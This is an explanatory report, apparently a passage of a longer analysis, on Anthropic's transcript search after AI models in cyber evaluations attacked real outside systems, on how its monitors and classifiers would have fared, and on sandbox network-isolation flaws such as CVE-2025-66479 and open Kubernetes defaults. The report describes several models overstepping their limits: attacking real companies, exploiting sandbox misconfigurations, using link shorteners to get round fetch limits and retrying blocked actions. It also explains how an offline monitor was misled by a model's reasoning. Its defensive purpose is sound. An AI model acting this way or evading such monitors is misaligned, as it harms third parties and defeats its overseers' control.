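After finding the January run, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests models for dangerous capabilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and the environments in which it trains models. The search also covered the logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of a task.

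Anthropic first searched its stored transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and, according to Anthropic, no other cases of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began the wider search of its transcripts. The search added some evidence that there weren't any more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gets this order wrong, reporting that Anthropic had to scan that many transcripts to find the incidents.

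Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the search. A search with only a 47% chance of catching any given incident would still catch all four about one time in twenty, so the result makes a very poor search unlikely but doesn't rule out a mediocre one. The four incidents were also relatively easy to find, because the models spent a long time on real systems and left many outside addresses in the transcripts. A model that made one brief connection would leave much less evidence.

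The first stage can flag transcripts in which the agent never connected to the internet, because models often write web addresses from memory or read them in documents. It may also miss real connections, because an agent can connect without leaving an address in the transcript. If the agent runs a command that downloads a package, for example, the transcript may show only the package's name. Whether the search would catch this depends on which other signs it used, and Anthropic gives only examples of these.

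The second stage had to find a few harmful runs among millions of harmless ones. The seven known harmful runs amount to about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts. If Claude had wrongly raised concerns about one flagged transcript in a thousand, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to check. A reviewer that raised concerns less readily would reduce that number but would probably also miss more real cases.

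Human review isn't fully reliable either. In a separate effort to find faulty training environments, Anthropic learned that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

In its experiments on the incident transcripts, Anthropic relied heavily on model-based graders and could not check all their outputs by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates from a single grader. The finding that no similar cases exist is closer to an absolute rate, so it should probably also be treated with caution.

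The phrase "similar or worse severity" doesn't cover lesser cases, and Anthropic described some a month later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee. Claude also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of these cases involved websites run by US government agencies. Anthropic considers the cases significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and says the ones it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

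Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This should make later transcript searches easier, because any successful connection from one of those evaluations to a public website would indicate a fault.

Other organisations have searched their records on a smaller scale. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, scanned around 40,000 past evaluation transcripts after an incident of its own, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

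The Next Web doubts that many developers could run a search as large as Anthropic's. It also points out that legal duties to report incidents, such as those in the EU's AI Act, begin when a company knows about one. A company that never searches its transcripts may therefore have nothing to report, which gives companies a reason not to look, although Anthropic did look and published what it found.

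### Runs that had internet access but didn't use it

All these searches look for things that agents did, so they miss runs in which an agent had internet access and never used it.

A search of transcripts can miss a test machine that someone has connected to the internet by mistake. In one run on such a machine, the agent might break into the fictional target after forty commands, retrieve the hidden text and stop. In another run of the same test, on a machine with the same fault, the agent might get stuck, try an outside address and reach a real company. The search can find the second run but not the first, because the first transcript looks just like one from a properly isolated machine. Somebody who checked the network configuration could find the fault in both cases before the runs began.

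Checking the configuration is also a much easier way to find the fault. Harmful runs were rare because the agent had to look outside the simulation, find a real system and then attack it, all in the same run. The connection was open whether or not the agent did any of this. If a mistake in a test's setup affects every run, one thorough check of the setup will find it, whereas a reviewer might have to go through tens of thousands of transcripts to find one harmful run.

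In August, Anthropic described another search, in which it ran automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal evaluations of unreleased models to look for escapes and misconfigurations. In the evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no escapes to outside resources. It did find "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of", none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. The search could find these misconfigurations because models had used them, so it may have missed others that no model used.

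Transcripts have an advantage over a configuration check because they record the past. Irregular has closed the connection, so nobody can now test what its machines could reach in January. Unless someone kept the old network settings or traffic logs, the transcripts may be the best evidence left. They are also needed to find out what an agent did with its access, which the settings alone can't show.

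Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run, so that they don't have to depend on a search months later.

### Testing the monitors on the incident transcripts

Anthropic also used the transcripts to test whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. It reports detailed results for the three incidents it disclosed in July. The monitors look for different things, so detections by different monitors can mean different things.

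The live blocking monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents gave the best results. They detect when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, then block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic says they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it doesn't give percentages. A failure would have been surprising, since Anthropic designed the monitors with these incidents in mind. An incident that nobody knew about when the monitors were built would be a harder test.

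The cyber classifiers, which stop people from using released models such as Claude Fable 5 for hacking, would also have blocked all three incidents. Anthropic tested three versions, and each one triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words) of the system prompt and instructions, probably because the instructions describe a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet.

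The classifiers would have prevented the harm by stopping the test. They would also have stopped it on a properly isolated network, so an alarm from them would not have shown that the connection was open.

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have caught two of the three incidents. Auto mode is a feature of Claude Code in which a classifier checks each proposed action and blocks those that seem dangerous. The agent sees the reason for the block and can try something else. The classifier would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied, but only 7% in the internal research model's run.

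Anthropic suggests that the third run looked too much like an ordinary capture-the-flag test, which the classifier had instructions not to block. Irregular described the same difficulty with its own monitoring.

The models also responded differently to being blocked. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and got blocked again. Anthropic thinks auto mode would eventually have stopped Mythos 5, because the model's attempts to get around the blocks were fairly simple, but says it didn't test this enough to know how often Mythos 5 would succeed.

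Anthropic's offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the fact, is the closest of these to the sampled reviews Anthropic relied on before July. One model reads the transcript, including the agent's reasoning, and a second stage filters what that model flags. The monitor would have caught the Opus 4.7 incident, where it flagged about half of the actions during the attack. But it flagged only around 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run, and Anthropic concludes it would probably have missed that incident.

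The monitor treated the attack as permitted because it relied on Mythos 5's repeated statements that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and gave the monitor only the prompts, commands and results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%.

The research model's run is evidence against hiding an agent's reasoning from monitors. The monitor flagged that incident, and Anthropic thinks it did so only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged nothing in the prompts, commands or results, perhaps because they didn't make it clear that anyone had been harmed. Reading the reasoning made the monitor miss one incident and catch another, so neither version of the monitor would have caught both.

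Anthropic says it will make its offline monitoring more robust to this kind of reasoning, and it is meanwhile running an additional classifier for similar incidents. The problem could also affect the search of 481 million transcripts, since Claude was the reviewer there too. That search did find the Mythos 5 run again, so the reviewer wasn't misled in the one case known to have misled another monitor. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewer could see the models' reasoning.

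## A sandbox that read an empty allowlist as no restriction

Irregular apparently never set up the isolation for its tests, but in late 2025 some users of Anthropic's sandbox-runtime did, chose the strictest option, and still got an open network. Claude Code uses this open-source package to confine the commands its agent runs, and users give it a list of domains that those commands may contact. According to Anthropic's documentation, an empty list blocked all network access, but in every version before 0.0.16 it left the network unrestricted. The advisory for the flaw is GitHub's *GHSA-9GQJ-5W7C-VX47* (2025), and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-66479.

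### How an empty list opened the network

Miggo's *CVE-2025-66479*, an analysis of the code, traces the error to a single comparison. Before running a command, the program checked whether the allowlist contained any domains. If it did, the program needed a proxy to check each connection against the list. If the list was empty, every connection should fail, so it was correct to run without a proxy.

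The program also used the result of its proxy check to determine whether to cut the command off from the network. An empty list needed no proxy, so the program applied no network restriction and ran the command with the machine's ordinary connection.

| Network setting | Intended access | Actual access before 0.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| No network settings at all | Everything | Everything |
| One domain listed | That domain only | That domain only |
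| Empty list | Nothing | Everything |

Deleting an entry from an allowlist normally reduces what an agent can reach. In this sandbox, every deletion did so except the last, which gave the agent access to the whole internet. A user who tested the sandbox with one permitted domain would have seen it block all the others, and would have expected an empty list to be stricter still.

The program gave no warning because no step had failed. The list was valid and the sandbox started. People who choose an empty list are also likely to give the agent work that doesn't need the network, and that work succeeds whether the network is open or closed. Anthropic wrote in its November 2025 documentation that a request to a new domain would trigger a permission prompt. With the restriction off, connections presumably went out without a prompt, but a user who expected no connections was unlikely to notice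 that it was missing.

With the patch, the program restricts the network whenever the policy contains any network settings, even an empty list, and then decides separately whether to use the proxy. On Linux, it runs the command in a new network namespace, a private set of network connections that starts out empty. The command can reach the network only if the program gives it a route to the proxy. The patched program still applies no restriction when the policy has no network settings, so a user who leaves them out by accident gets an open network.

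### From release to advisory

Anthropic announced the sandbox in October 2025 in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). The GitHub user bendrucker raised the flaw on 18 November. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found it independently and says he reported it to Anthropic on 21 November. Anthropic released the corrected package on 24 November and a corrected version of Claude Code two days later. GitHub reserved the CVE number on 2 December and published the official vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-66479 (GCVE-0-2025-66479)* (2025), on 4 December. The advisory came out the same day and thanks bendrucker but not Guan.

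Guan found the error by reading the source code, which he could do because Anthropic had published it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of inspection for faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal. He then confirmed the flaw in Claude Code by making connections that an empty list should have blocked. Anyone could have run that test on the day of the release, but only someone who doubted that the setting worked would have had a reason to.

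Guan and the official record disagree about how serious the flaw was. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists a low severity score of 1.8 out of 10. According to the advisory's breakdown, the score is for an attacker who is already on the machine with high privileges, and the attack requires some particular condition, presumably the empty list. The score also reflects only a small loss of confidentiality and no effect on other systems. Guan thought it understated the risk to people who had relied on the documented isolation. In his tests, he could scan the internal network and send data to outside servers.

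For a sandbox that runs agents, Guan's view seems closer to the truth, though the low score is partly justified. The flaw helped an outsider only if code was already running in the sandbox, and it affected only policies with no allowed domains. But people use a sandbox because they don't fully trust the code inside it. An attacker doesn't need privileges on the machine if the agent can pick up a malicious instruction from a web page or a file and carry it out. It is also odd to score the flaw as having no effect on other systems when the setting was meant to keep commands from reaching them.

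Guan also objected to how Anthropic informed its users of the flaw. The CVE covers only sandbox-runtime. When he asked for a separate one for Claude Code, Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library", according to The Register's *Even Claude agrees*. That is accurate, but many Claude Code users have probably never heard of that library. By Guan's account, the release notes for the corrected version of Claude Code mentioned a fix to how the proxy looked up domain names but did not mention security.

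Users who installed the update got the fix even if they didn't know about the flaw, but those who didn't know had no reason to review their earlier runs. Someone who had run an agent on confidential files with an empty allowlist might have wanted to check the network logs or replace some passwords.

### Empty lists in other agent tools

An empty allowlist can mean that the user wants to permit nothing or that the user hasn't written any rules yet. Anthropic's documentation specified the first meaning but its code implemented the second, so the behavior was a bug. Other products use the second meaning on purpose.

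Blaxel, a company that hosts sandboxes for agents, has a setting with the same name as Anthropic's, `allowedDomains`. Blaxel's *Proxy domains* explains that the proxy first blocks any request that matches the list of forbidden domains. If the allowlist has entries, the proxy then blocks any request that matches none of them. It allows everything else, and Blaxel tells users that an empty allowlist therefore permits every domain that isn't forbidden. This suits customers who want to forbid only a few sites. But if an administrator copies an empty list from Claude Code to Blaxel, the agent goes from having no access to having full access, and neither product will report an error.

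htekdev's *Network Sandboxing*, the documentation of a small open-source agent tool, gives a different reason for the same choice. With an empty or missing list, scripts can reach any host, so that upgrading doesn't silently break setups from before the tool had a sandbox. This spares existing users a failure they would have noticed. It also means that somebody can upgrade to a version with a network sandbox, never write a policy, and carry on with no restriction at all.

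An empty value can also remove existing rules. According to E2B's *Internet access*, a guide to another hosted sandbox, an update to the network settings replaces the old rules instead of adding to them, and an empty update clears them all. Suppose a programmer restricts a running sandbox to one site and later tries to tighten the limit with an update that blocks a single address. The update succeeds, but the sandbox can now reach everything except that address.

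Docker avoids guessing in its agent sandboxes. If the user hasn't chosen a starting level of network access, the program asks for one.

### When the sandbox can't start

With CVE-2025-66479, the sandbox started but didn't restrict the network. A sandbox can also fail to start, and by default Claude Code then continues without it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead.

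The default matters most for organisations whose machines run different operating systems. The sandbox relies on macOS and Linux features and doesn't run on native Windows, where Claude Code runs commands unconfined. An organisation could therefore send every developer the same settings and have agents confined on some laptops but not others. With `failIfUnavailable` on, Claude Code won't start on the Windows machines. Anthropic suggests either leaving those machines out of the policy or moving their users into a Linux environment on Windows.

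Setting names can also mislead. Claude Code has a "strict sandbox mode", which stops the agent from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. It doesn't cover a sandbox that fails to start, and Anthropic tells users who want that protection to also turn on `failIfUnavailable`. An administrator who enabled only strict mode could reasonably believe that no command would run outside the sandbox.

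Without strict mode, an agent may retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. Usually a person or a classifier has to approve the retry. But if the user has a rule that allows a command such as `curl`, which fetches web pages, that rule also approves the retry, and the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. The user may have written the rule to avoid repeated prompts for a command they expected to run inside the sandbox.

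Continuing without a sandbox is easier to defend when somebody is watching. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code shows a warning before it falls back to running commands unsandboxed, and the usual permission prompts presumably still apply to those commands. A developer who is present can read the warning and check each command. If the agent is running overnight with its prompts turned off, nobody reads the warning and nothing else stops a command.

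Some designs allow no fallback. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a design guide for another agent product, requires a sandbox around every process the agent controls and uses Anthropic's package as its example.

Anthropic tried a similarly absolute design in Claude Cowork and had to soften it. The first version ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside the virtual machine but continued to run the agent's code inside it. This is better than either extreme, because the code stays confined and the user can still talk to the agent if the virtual machine fails.

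### When the proxy or the policy server is down

If a filter starts correctly and then breaks, the result depends on whether the agent has another route to the network. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands have no direct connection, so their requests should fail if the proxy stops. Programs that ignore the proxy already fail for this reason, even when they try to reach a permitted site. If a sandbox left the direct connection in place and relied on programs to follow its proxy settings, those same programs would accidentally bypass the filter.

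Companies can also have Claude Code download their rules from Anthropic's server each time it starts. According to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings*, if the download fails, Claude Code uses the last copy it saved. If the machine has never downloaded the rules, Claude Code runs without them, apart from any rules already installed on the device, and warns the user in interactive sessions. Even when the server is working, a session can open before the first download finishes and run briefly without the rules.

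A setting called `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` makes Claude Code exit unless it can download fresh rules. This setting may come from the same server as the rules, in which case a new machine that can't reach the server won't have the setting and won't exit. Anthropic therefore lets administrators install the setting on the device beforehand. Anthropic also exempts the login commands from the check, because an expired login can cause the download to fail, and the user would otherwise have no way to fix it.

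Anthropic warns that if its server is unreachable, nobody with this setting can start Claude Code. One blocked address in a company firewall could stop every developer's work, though somebody would fix it quickly. Under the default, the same blocked address would leave new machines without the company's rules for as long as users ignored the warning. Companies that distribute the rules through their own gateway get the stricter behaviour automatically, so the default varies even within one product.

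Anthropic made several related changes in November 2026. Developers who write their own checks on an agent's actions can now choose to have an action blocked if the check fails. Claude Desktop now shows a notice when the organisation's rules haven't loaded. For some users of auto mode, if Anthropic's server can't check an action, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses instead of falling back on a built-in classifier. With the first and last changes, someone will probably notice a failed check that would previously have gone unnoticed.

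### When a rule can't be parsed

When a program can't understand a rule, the obvious response of skipping it and applying the others is safer with an allowlist than with a blocklist. Skipping a garbled allowlist entry blocks a site that should have been open, and a user will probably complain, whereas a site that should have been blocked stays open if the program skips its blocklist entry.

Claude Code treats the two lists differently for this reason. Some network addresses can be read either as an address alone or as an address followed by a port number. Claude Code blocks both readings when the entry is in a list of forbidden addresses, but in an allowlist it picks the narrower reading or drops the entry. A forbidden entry that it can't parse at all blocks nothing, because the program can't determine what the user wanted to forbid.

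Blaxel's proxy treats a malformed pattern as a literal domain name, so Blaxel tells users that a typo "fails safe and matches nothing extra". That is right for allowlists, but a typo in the forbidden list leaves the site the user meant to block reachable.

Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains how Claude Code handles invalid values in each setting. Claude Code drops most of them and enforces the rest of the policy, but it replaces some with something stricter. Those errors are easy to find because the stricter values inconvenience users. If the list of permitted MCP servers (programs that give an agent extra tools) is invalid, Claude Code permits no servers. If the setting that limits which organisation may log in is invalid, nobody can log in.

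Anthropic makes two deliberate exceptions. Claude Code drops an invalid list of forbidden MCP servers with a warning, because forbidding every server would block ones the administrator never named. It also ignores an invalid limit on which of its versions may run, so that one bad policy update can't block startup everywhere. In both cases, the strict response could do more damage than the mistake. This reasoning is weaker for the forbidden list, because the administrator had made clear that some servers were dangerous.

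The setting that turns on the sandbox isn't on Anthropic's list of stricter replacements, so Claude Code apparently drops an invalid value there as it does most others. If the policy file itself is malformed, for example because of a missing bracket, Claude Code ignores everything in it, including the settings that would have failed closed. It reports the error at startup, in a dialog for interactive sessions and in the error output for automated runs. People have little reason to read that output when an automated run finishes its task.

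### The case for failing open

The best argument for failing open comes from systems where a refusal can kill someone. An electrically locked fire exit should unlock in a power cut, even though this lets burglars in. Massacci's objection about moving vehicles is similar. It is weak for a coding agent, but would be stronger if the agent operated equipment that people depend on.

Availability is a more relevant argument for failing open, because a company that relies on agents loses a lot of work if a policy server fails and every agent stops. The people who choose a product's defaults also hear from customers who can't start it, but rarely from customers whose sandbox is missing. That gives them a commercial reason to fail open, though doing so isn't necessarily good for the customer.

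The strongest argument for letting Claude Code continue with a warning when its sandbox can't start is that people switch off controls that get in their way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid constant permission prompts. One is the sandbox, which it calls "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. The other is a flag that disables all the prompts. If Claude Code stops when the sandbox can't start, some users will choose the flag because it is easy to set, and they may end up less protected than if Claude Code had continued.

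This is a good argument for making sandboxes easier to install and repair, but a less convincing one for failing open. A person who switches off a control knows that it is off, so they can be more careful about what they give the agent or switch the control back on later. Someone whose sandbox failed open may keep trusting it with confidential files. Organisations can also use managed settings to prevent users from switching the control off, although this makes it more important that the settings don't break everyone's work.

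Security standards generally favour denying access over allowing it. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, includes a rule that networks should deny traffic by default and another that a system shouldn't become insecure when a boundary device such as a firewall fails. An agent tool that keeps running without its sandbox seems to break the second rule, unless something else still confines the agent.

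Failing closed is probably the better default for agents that run unattended. It stops the task, which somebody will notice. For a developer who reads each command, a fallback with a clear warning is reasonable. Neither default would have helped with CVE-2025-66479, because both apply only when the software detects that something is missing or broken, and sandbox-runtime detected no fault when it read the empty allowlist as no restriction.

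## Network rules that are accepted but not enforced, or drawn too wide

Anthropic could fix sandbox-runtime by changing one program, because the same program read the rules and enforced them. In Kubernetes, the most common system for running large numbers of containers (isolated packages of software that share a machine), one part stores the network rules and a separate part, which the administrator has to install, enforces them. If the enforcing part is missing, Kubernetes still accepts every rule.

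### Which connections Kubernetes allows

Kubernetes runs containers in small groups called pods, spread over a set of machines called a cluster. An administrator limits what pods can reach by writing a network policy. Here is one for a hypothetical agent that should reach only a package server:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-egress
  namespace: evals
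spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      role: agent
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
  egress:
  - to:
    - ipBlock:
        cidr: 10.0.0.0/24
    ports:
    - protocol: TCP
      port: 443
```

The policy covers pods labeled `role: agent` in the `evals` namespace, a named section of the cluster. They may connect only to port 443 at any of the 256 addresses in the range.

According to the official Kubernetes documentation, *Network Policies*, a pod can make any outgoing connection until a policy both selects it and covers egress. After that, it can make only the connections that a policy allows. Any pod that an administrator forgets to cover therefore stays open. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite, denying access by default. Kubernetes leaves the network open because this makes it easier to move older applications into a cluster.

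An administrator can close a namespace with a policy that selects every pod and lists no permitted connections. But Kubernetes has no built-in way to apply such a policy to all namespaces, so someone has to remember to add it to each new one.

Network policies can only add permissions. If several select the same pod, the pod can make any connection that at least one of them allows. The order of the policies never matters, which makes them easier to reason about, but a broad policy can make a strict one ineffective. Suppose a package fails to install, and somebody adds a second policy that lets every pod in the namespace connect anywhere. The installation now works, but the first policy no longer restricts anything, even though it is still in the cluster, unchanged. Adding a third policy can't restore the restriction, so someone has to find the second one and delete it.

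Deleting a Kubernetes network policy can only narrow what a pod may reach, unless it is the last policy that selects the pod. Deleting that one gives the pod access to the whole network. Kubernetes is designed to work this way, but sandbox-runtime's allowlist did the same because of a bug.

### From the file to the filter

When the administrator submits the policy file, the cluster stores it. A network plugin then reads the policy, finds the pods it selects, and sets up filters for them. The policy can fail to take effect at several points in this process, usually without an error.

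Some mistakes leave the file valid. The `policyTypes` line determines whether a policy covers incoming traffic, outgoing traffic or both. If the line is missing, Kubernetes applies the policy to incoming traffic, and to outgoing traffic only if the file lists permitted outgoing connections. The example policy has such a list, so it would still restrict outgoing traffic without the line. But if the administrator also deletes the list, intending to cut the agent off completely, the policy covers only incoming traffic and the agent can connect to anything.

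A single dash can also widen a rule. If a rule describes both a group of namespaces and a group of pods, a destination has to match both descriptions, but an extra dash before the second description lets it match either one.

The policy also has to match the pod's labels and namespace. If somebody labels the pod `role: agents` or creates it in another namespace, the policy doesn't select it and the pod stays open. Kubernetes can't treat a policy that selects no pods as an error, because administrators may write a policy before they start the pods it covers.

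The documentation warns twice that a network policy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin supports it. An administrator who lists the cluster's policies will still see an unenforced policy, and could show it to an auditor as proof that the agent has no internet access.

Even plugins that do enforce policies usually skip pods that share their machine's own network connection, a setting called `hostNetwork`.

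A pod that starts before the network plugin has processed a new policy may also run unprotected until the plugin applies it, and Kubernetes offers no way to find out when the policy has taken effect. The delay is probably short and hardly matters for a web server that runs for months. But a testing system that creates a new pod and a new policy for every run could have an unprotected period each time.

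A strict policy is easy to notice when it is enforced. Blocking all outgoing traffic also blocks DNS, the service that translates names such as pypi.org into network addresses, so many programs fail until the administrator adds a rule to allow it. If everything keeps working after someone applies such a policy, the policy probably isn't in force. Partial support for a feature can be just as noticeable. For example, a plugin that doesn't support port ranges applies the rule to the first port only, and users notice when connections to the other ports fail.

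As of Kubernetes 1.36, network policies can't log which connections the cluster accepted or blocked, though some plugins add their own logs. The surest way to find out whether a policy works is to test connections. An example setup in *Agent Sandbox*, a related Kubernetes project for running agents, includes a script that checks both refused and permitted connections.

### Published applications without a working policy

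Most clusters are private, so it is hard to measure how often people run applications without network policies. In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) instead studied 287 published open-source applications from six organisations, including the software company Bitnami, Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency. Each application was a Helm chart, a package of configuration files that people can install in their own clusters. The researchers analysed the files, then installed each application in an empty cluster and recorded which ports it actually opened.

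They found 634 misconfigurations in 259 of the applications. The most common was the lack of an active network policy, which affected 241 applications, or 84% of all those studied. The researchers had included only applications that ran with default or near-default settings, so all 241 worked without a policy.

Of Bitnami's 158 applications, 48 included a network policy, but only two of those enabled it by default.

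The researchers then switched on the policies in all 101 applications that had them and checked again. Misconfigured ports were still reachable in 18. In some cases, a strict policy had no effect on the pods it selected because they used `hostNetwork`. Bufalino and colleagues conclude that policies failed to fix the misconfigurations in most cases, which seems too strong given these counts. But a policy that is switched on and still lets unwanted connections through would be harder to notice than a missing one.

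The study is about attackers who control one container and want to reach others in the same cluster, so it didn't test whether the applications could reach the internet. Still, if no policy selects a pod, its outgoing traffic is unrestricted too. The 84% figure may understate the problem for outgoing traffic, since a policy that covers only incoming traffic counts as a policy.

When the researchers reported their findings, the developers agreed that these were misconfigurations but disagreed about who should write the policies. One developer doubted that policies belonged in a published package because they are "so specific to each user". Another suggested that users who care about security start by blocking all traffic and then allow what they need. Bufalino and colleagues call it unsafe and "fundamentally incorrect" to leave policies out.

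The developers have a point about outside connections, because a publisher can't know which sites each user needs. But it does know which of its own components need to connect to each other. Publishers also hear about a policy that is too strict, because the application breaks for some users, but are unlikely to hear about a missing one. This may help explain why applications published for reuse had 3.35 misconfigurations on average, compared with 1.11 for applications that organisations wrote for themselves. The disagreement resembles the one between Anthropic and Irregular, where each company could assume that the other had taken care of the network.

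Wikimedia has a good solution. Its developers declare the ports each application needs to communicate with other components, and a program generates the network policies from those declarations. If a developer forgets to declare a port, the connection fails and they find out.

Bufalino and colleagues compared 11 existing security tools, and none detected every type of misconfiguration. Some platforms can record a cluster's traffic and generate policies from it, but this assumes that all the recorded traffic is legitimate. In a cluster that is already too open, such a tool could generate policies that allow the excess access. The guidelines that many tools follow also give little coverage to network policies. One widely used benchmark has 30 recommendations about securing the cluster's control interface and only two about network policies. One of those two is to have a policy in every namespace,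 which a policy that allows all traffic would satisfy.

### How Hawk turns a setting into a rule

METR, the evaluator investigating Anthropic's incidents, has reversed the Kubernetes default in Hawk, its system for running agent evaluations. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a sandbox with no network settings can reach only the cluster's DNS service and the other containers in the same sandbox. The agent doesn't need a connection to its model because a trusted program outside the sandbox makes all the model calls and passes the agent's commands in.

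A test's author describes its containers in a Docker Compose file. Hawk reads the file's network setting and turns it into rules for Cilium, a network plugin that enforces policies.

| Setting in the Compose file | Internet access in Hawk |
|---|---|
| `network_mode: none` | None, and no contact with other containers |
| A network marked `internal: true` | None |
| Nothing | None, unless another container in the sandbox turns it on |
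| `network_mode: bridge` | The whole internet, for every container in the sandbox except those set to `none` |

The last row is a potential trap, because one container's setting can give the others internet access. Suppose a test puts an agent and a database on their own network, which isn't marked internal, and the author sets a third container to `bridge` so it can download maps. The agent then gets internet access too.

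Hawk catches some of these mistakes by refusing to start the test until the author fixes the file. If one container is configured for internet access while another is only on an internal network, Hawk rejects the file "rather than quietly putting the service online". It also rejects the file if one container is set to `bridge`, another has no network setting, and the file declares no networks. Any value of `network_mode` other than the two in the table is rejected too.

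METR has dealt with wrong labels in a similar way. A cluster-wide policy covers every pod in the namespaces that Hawk uses for sandboxes, whatever the pod's label. A pod that matches no rule allowing traffic loses all outgoing access, including DNS, whereas a mislabelled pod in an ordinary cluster may end up with access to the whole internet.

Hawk also has a strict level, where the person running the evaluation decides which sites the sandbox can reach. If that person allows none and a test requests internet access, Hawk refuses to run the test. This check compares the access a test requests with the access the evaluator allows, which nobody did for Irregular's tests. But strict is the default only if the operator of the installation chooses it, and at the standard level the test's own file sets which sites the sandbox can reach.

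METR warns that these guarantees hold only when Hawk runs the sandbox on Kubernetes. Hawk can also run it in Docker on a developer's machine or on cloud providers such as EC2 and Modal, and each of these applies its own network rules. METR tells users to "verify isolation against the provider before relying on it".

Moving a test from one provider to another can therefore give the agent internet access it didn't have before. The documentation of tsk-ai, a tool for running coding agents, describes Docker's default network as having direct internet access. If a test's file has no network setting, the agent probably has internet access on the developer's laptop and none in Hawk's cluster. A test moved from the cluster to the laptop will still pass, so the developer may not notice that the agent has gained access. The reverse move is easier to catch, because a test that needs the internet will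 fail in the cluster.

Hawk doesn't yet check automatically that a sandbox is closed before a sensitive evaluation. METR advises users to read the final list of rules and look for entries that allow the whole internet. This check is useful, but the list shows only what Hawk has asked the cluster to do.

### Defaults in other sandboxes

Sandbox providers differ on whether internet access is on by default. E2B and Novita AI's *Sandbox internet access* both describe it as on and suggest turning it off for security-sensitive work, so a customer who forgets has an open sandbox. Microsoft's *Network and Isolation*, the guide to a sandbox called Quicksand, describes access as off by default and shows a download failing as a result. kagent's *Agent Sandbox* also describes access as off by default. kagent appears to rely on Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, and if so, its default depends on that package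 handling an empty allowlist correctly.

| Sandbox | Outgoing access if the user sets nothing |
|---|---|
| E2B | Whole internet |
| Novita AI | Whole internet |
| Docker Sandboxes | Only TCP connections (the kind that websites use) that match a policy rule |
| Microsoft Quicksand | None |
| kagent | None |
| Hawk on Kubernetes | None |

An open default is defensible for a general product. Most customers want an agent that can install packages, and they would have to change a closed default before doing anything useful.

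Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source software for testing models, can run an agent's commands in several kinds of sandbox. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* lists two built-in types, one that uses a Docker container and one called `local` that runs commands in the same file system as the evaluation. The institute says to use `local` only when the whole evaluation is already inside another sandbox. Someone who picks it on an ordinary computer in effect has no sandbox, even though `local` is listed as a sandbox type.

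When Inspect uses Modal, Modal's `block_network` setting overrides the network mode in the Compose file, according to Meridian Labs' documentation. A reviewer who reads only the network mode could therefore be wrong about what the agent can reach.

Support for network limits varies too. Harbor's *Network Policy* describes a framework that can run the same task on many providers. All of them support full internet access, 17 support a sandbox with no network, and 12 support an allowlist, in some cases only for tasks with a single container. Because only full access works on every provider, it is tempting for anyone who wants a portable task. An empty allowlist blocks all outgoing traffic in Harbor but has the opposite effect in Blaxel.

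### What each layer of filtering leaves open

The simplest way to limit outgoing traffic is to give the sandbox no direct route to the outside, because then there is no filter rule to get wrong. tsk-ai lists this among the advantages of its design. If something breaks, the agent has no connection instead of an unrestricted one.

Trusted software can still move data in and out of a container that has no network access. In Hawk, the evaluation program can run commands and copy files in such a container through the cluster's control interface. Test designers can use this route to pass messages between an isolated container and the agent, so they have to consider what those messages might contain.

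Firewalls and Kubernetes network policies filter traffic by address and port. They can restrict an agent to one group of machines but can't restrict what it requests from them. An address can also give access to more than its owner intended. METR warns that permitting an address range permits whatever the machines there pass on, and many unrelated websites may share one machine. A Kubernetes policy that denies everything is guaranteed to block only three protocols, and whether it blocks others depends on the network plugin.

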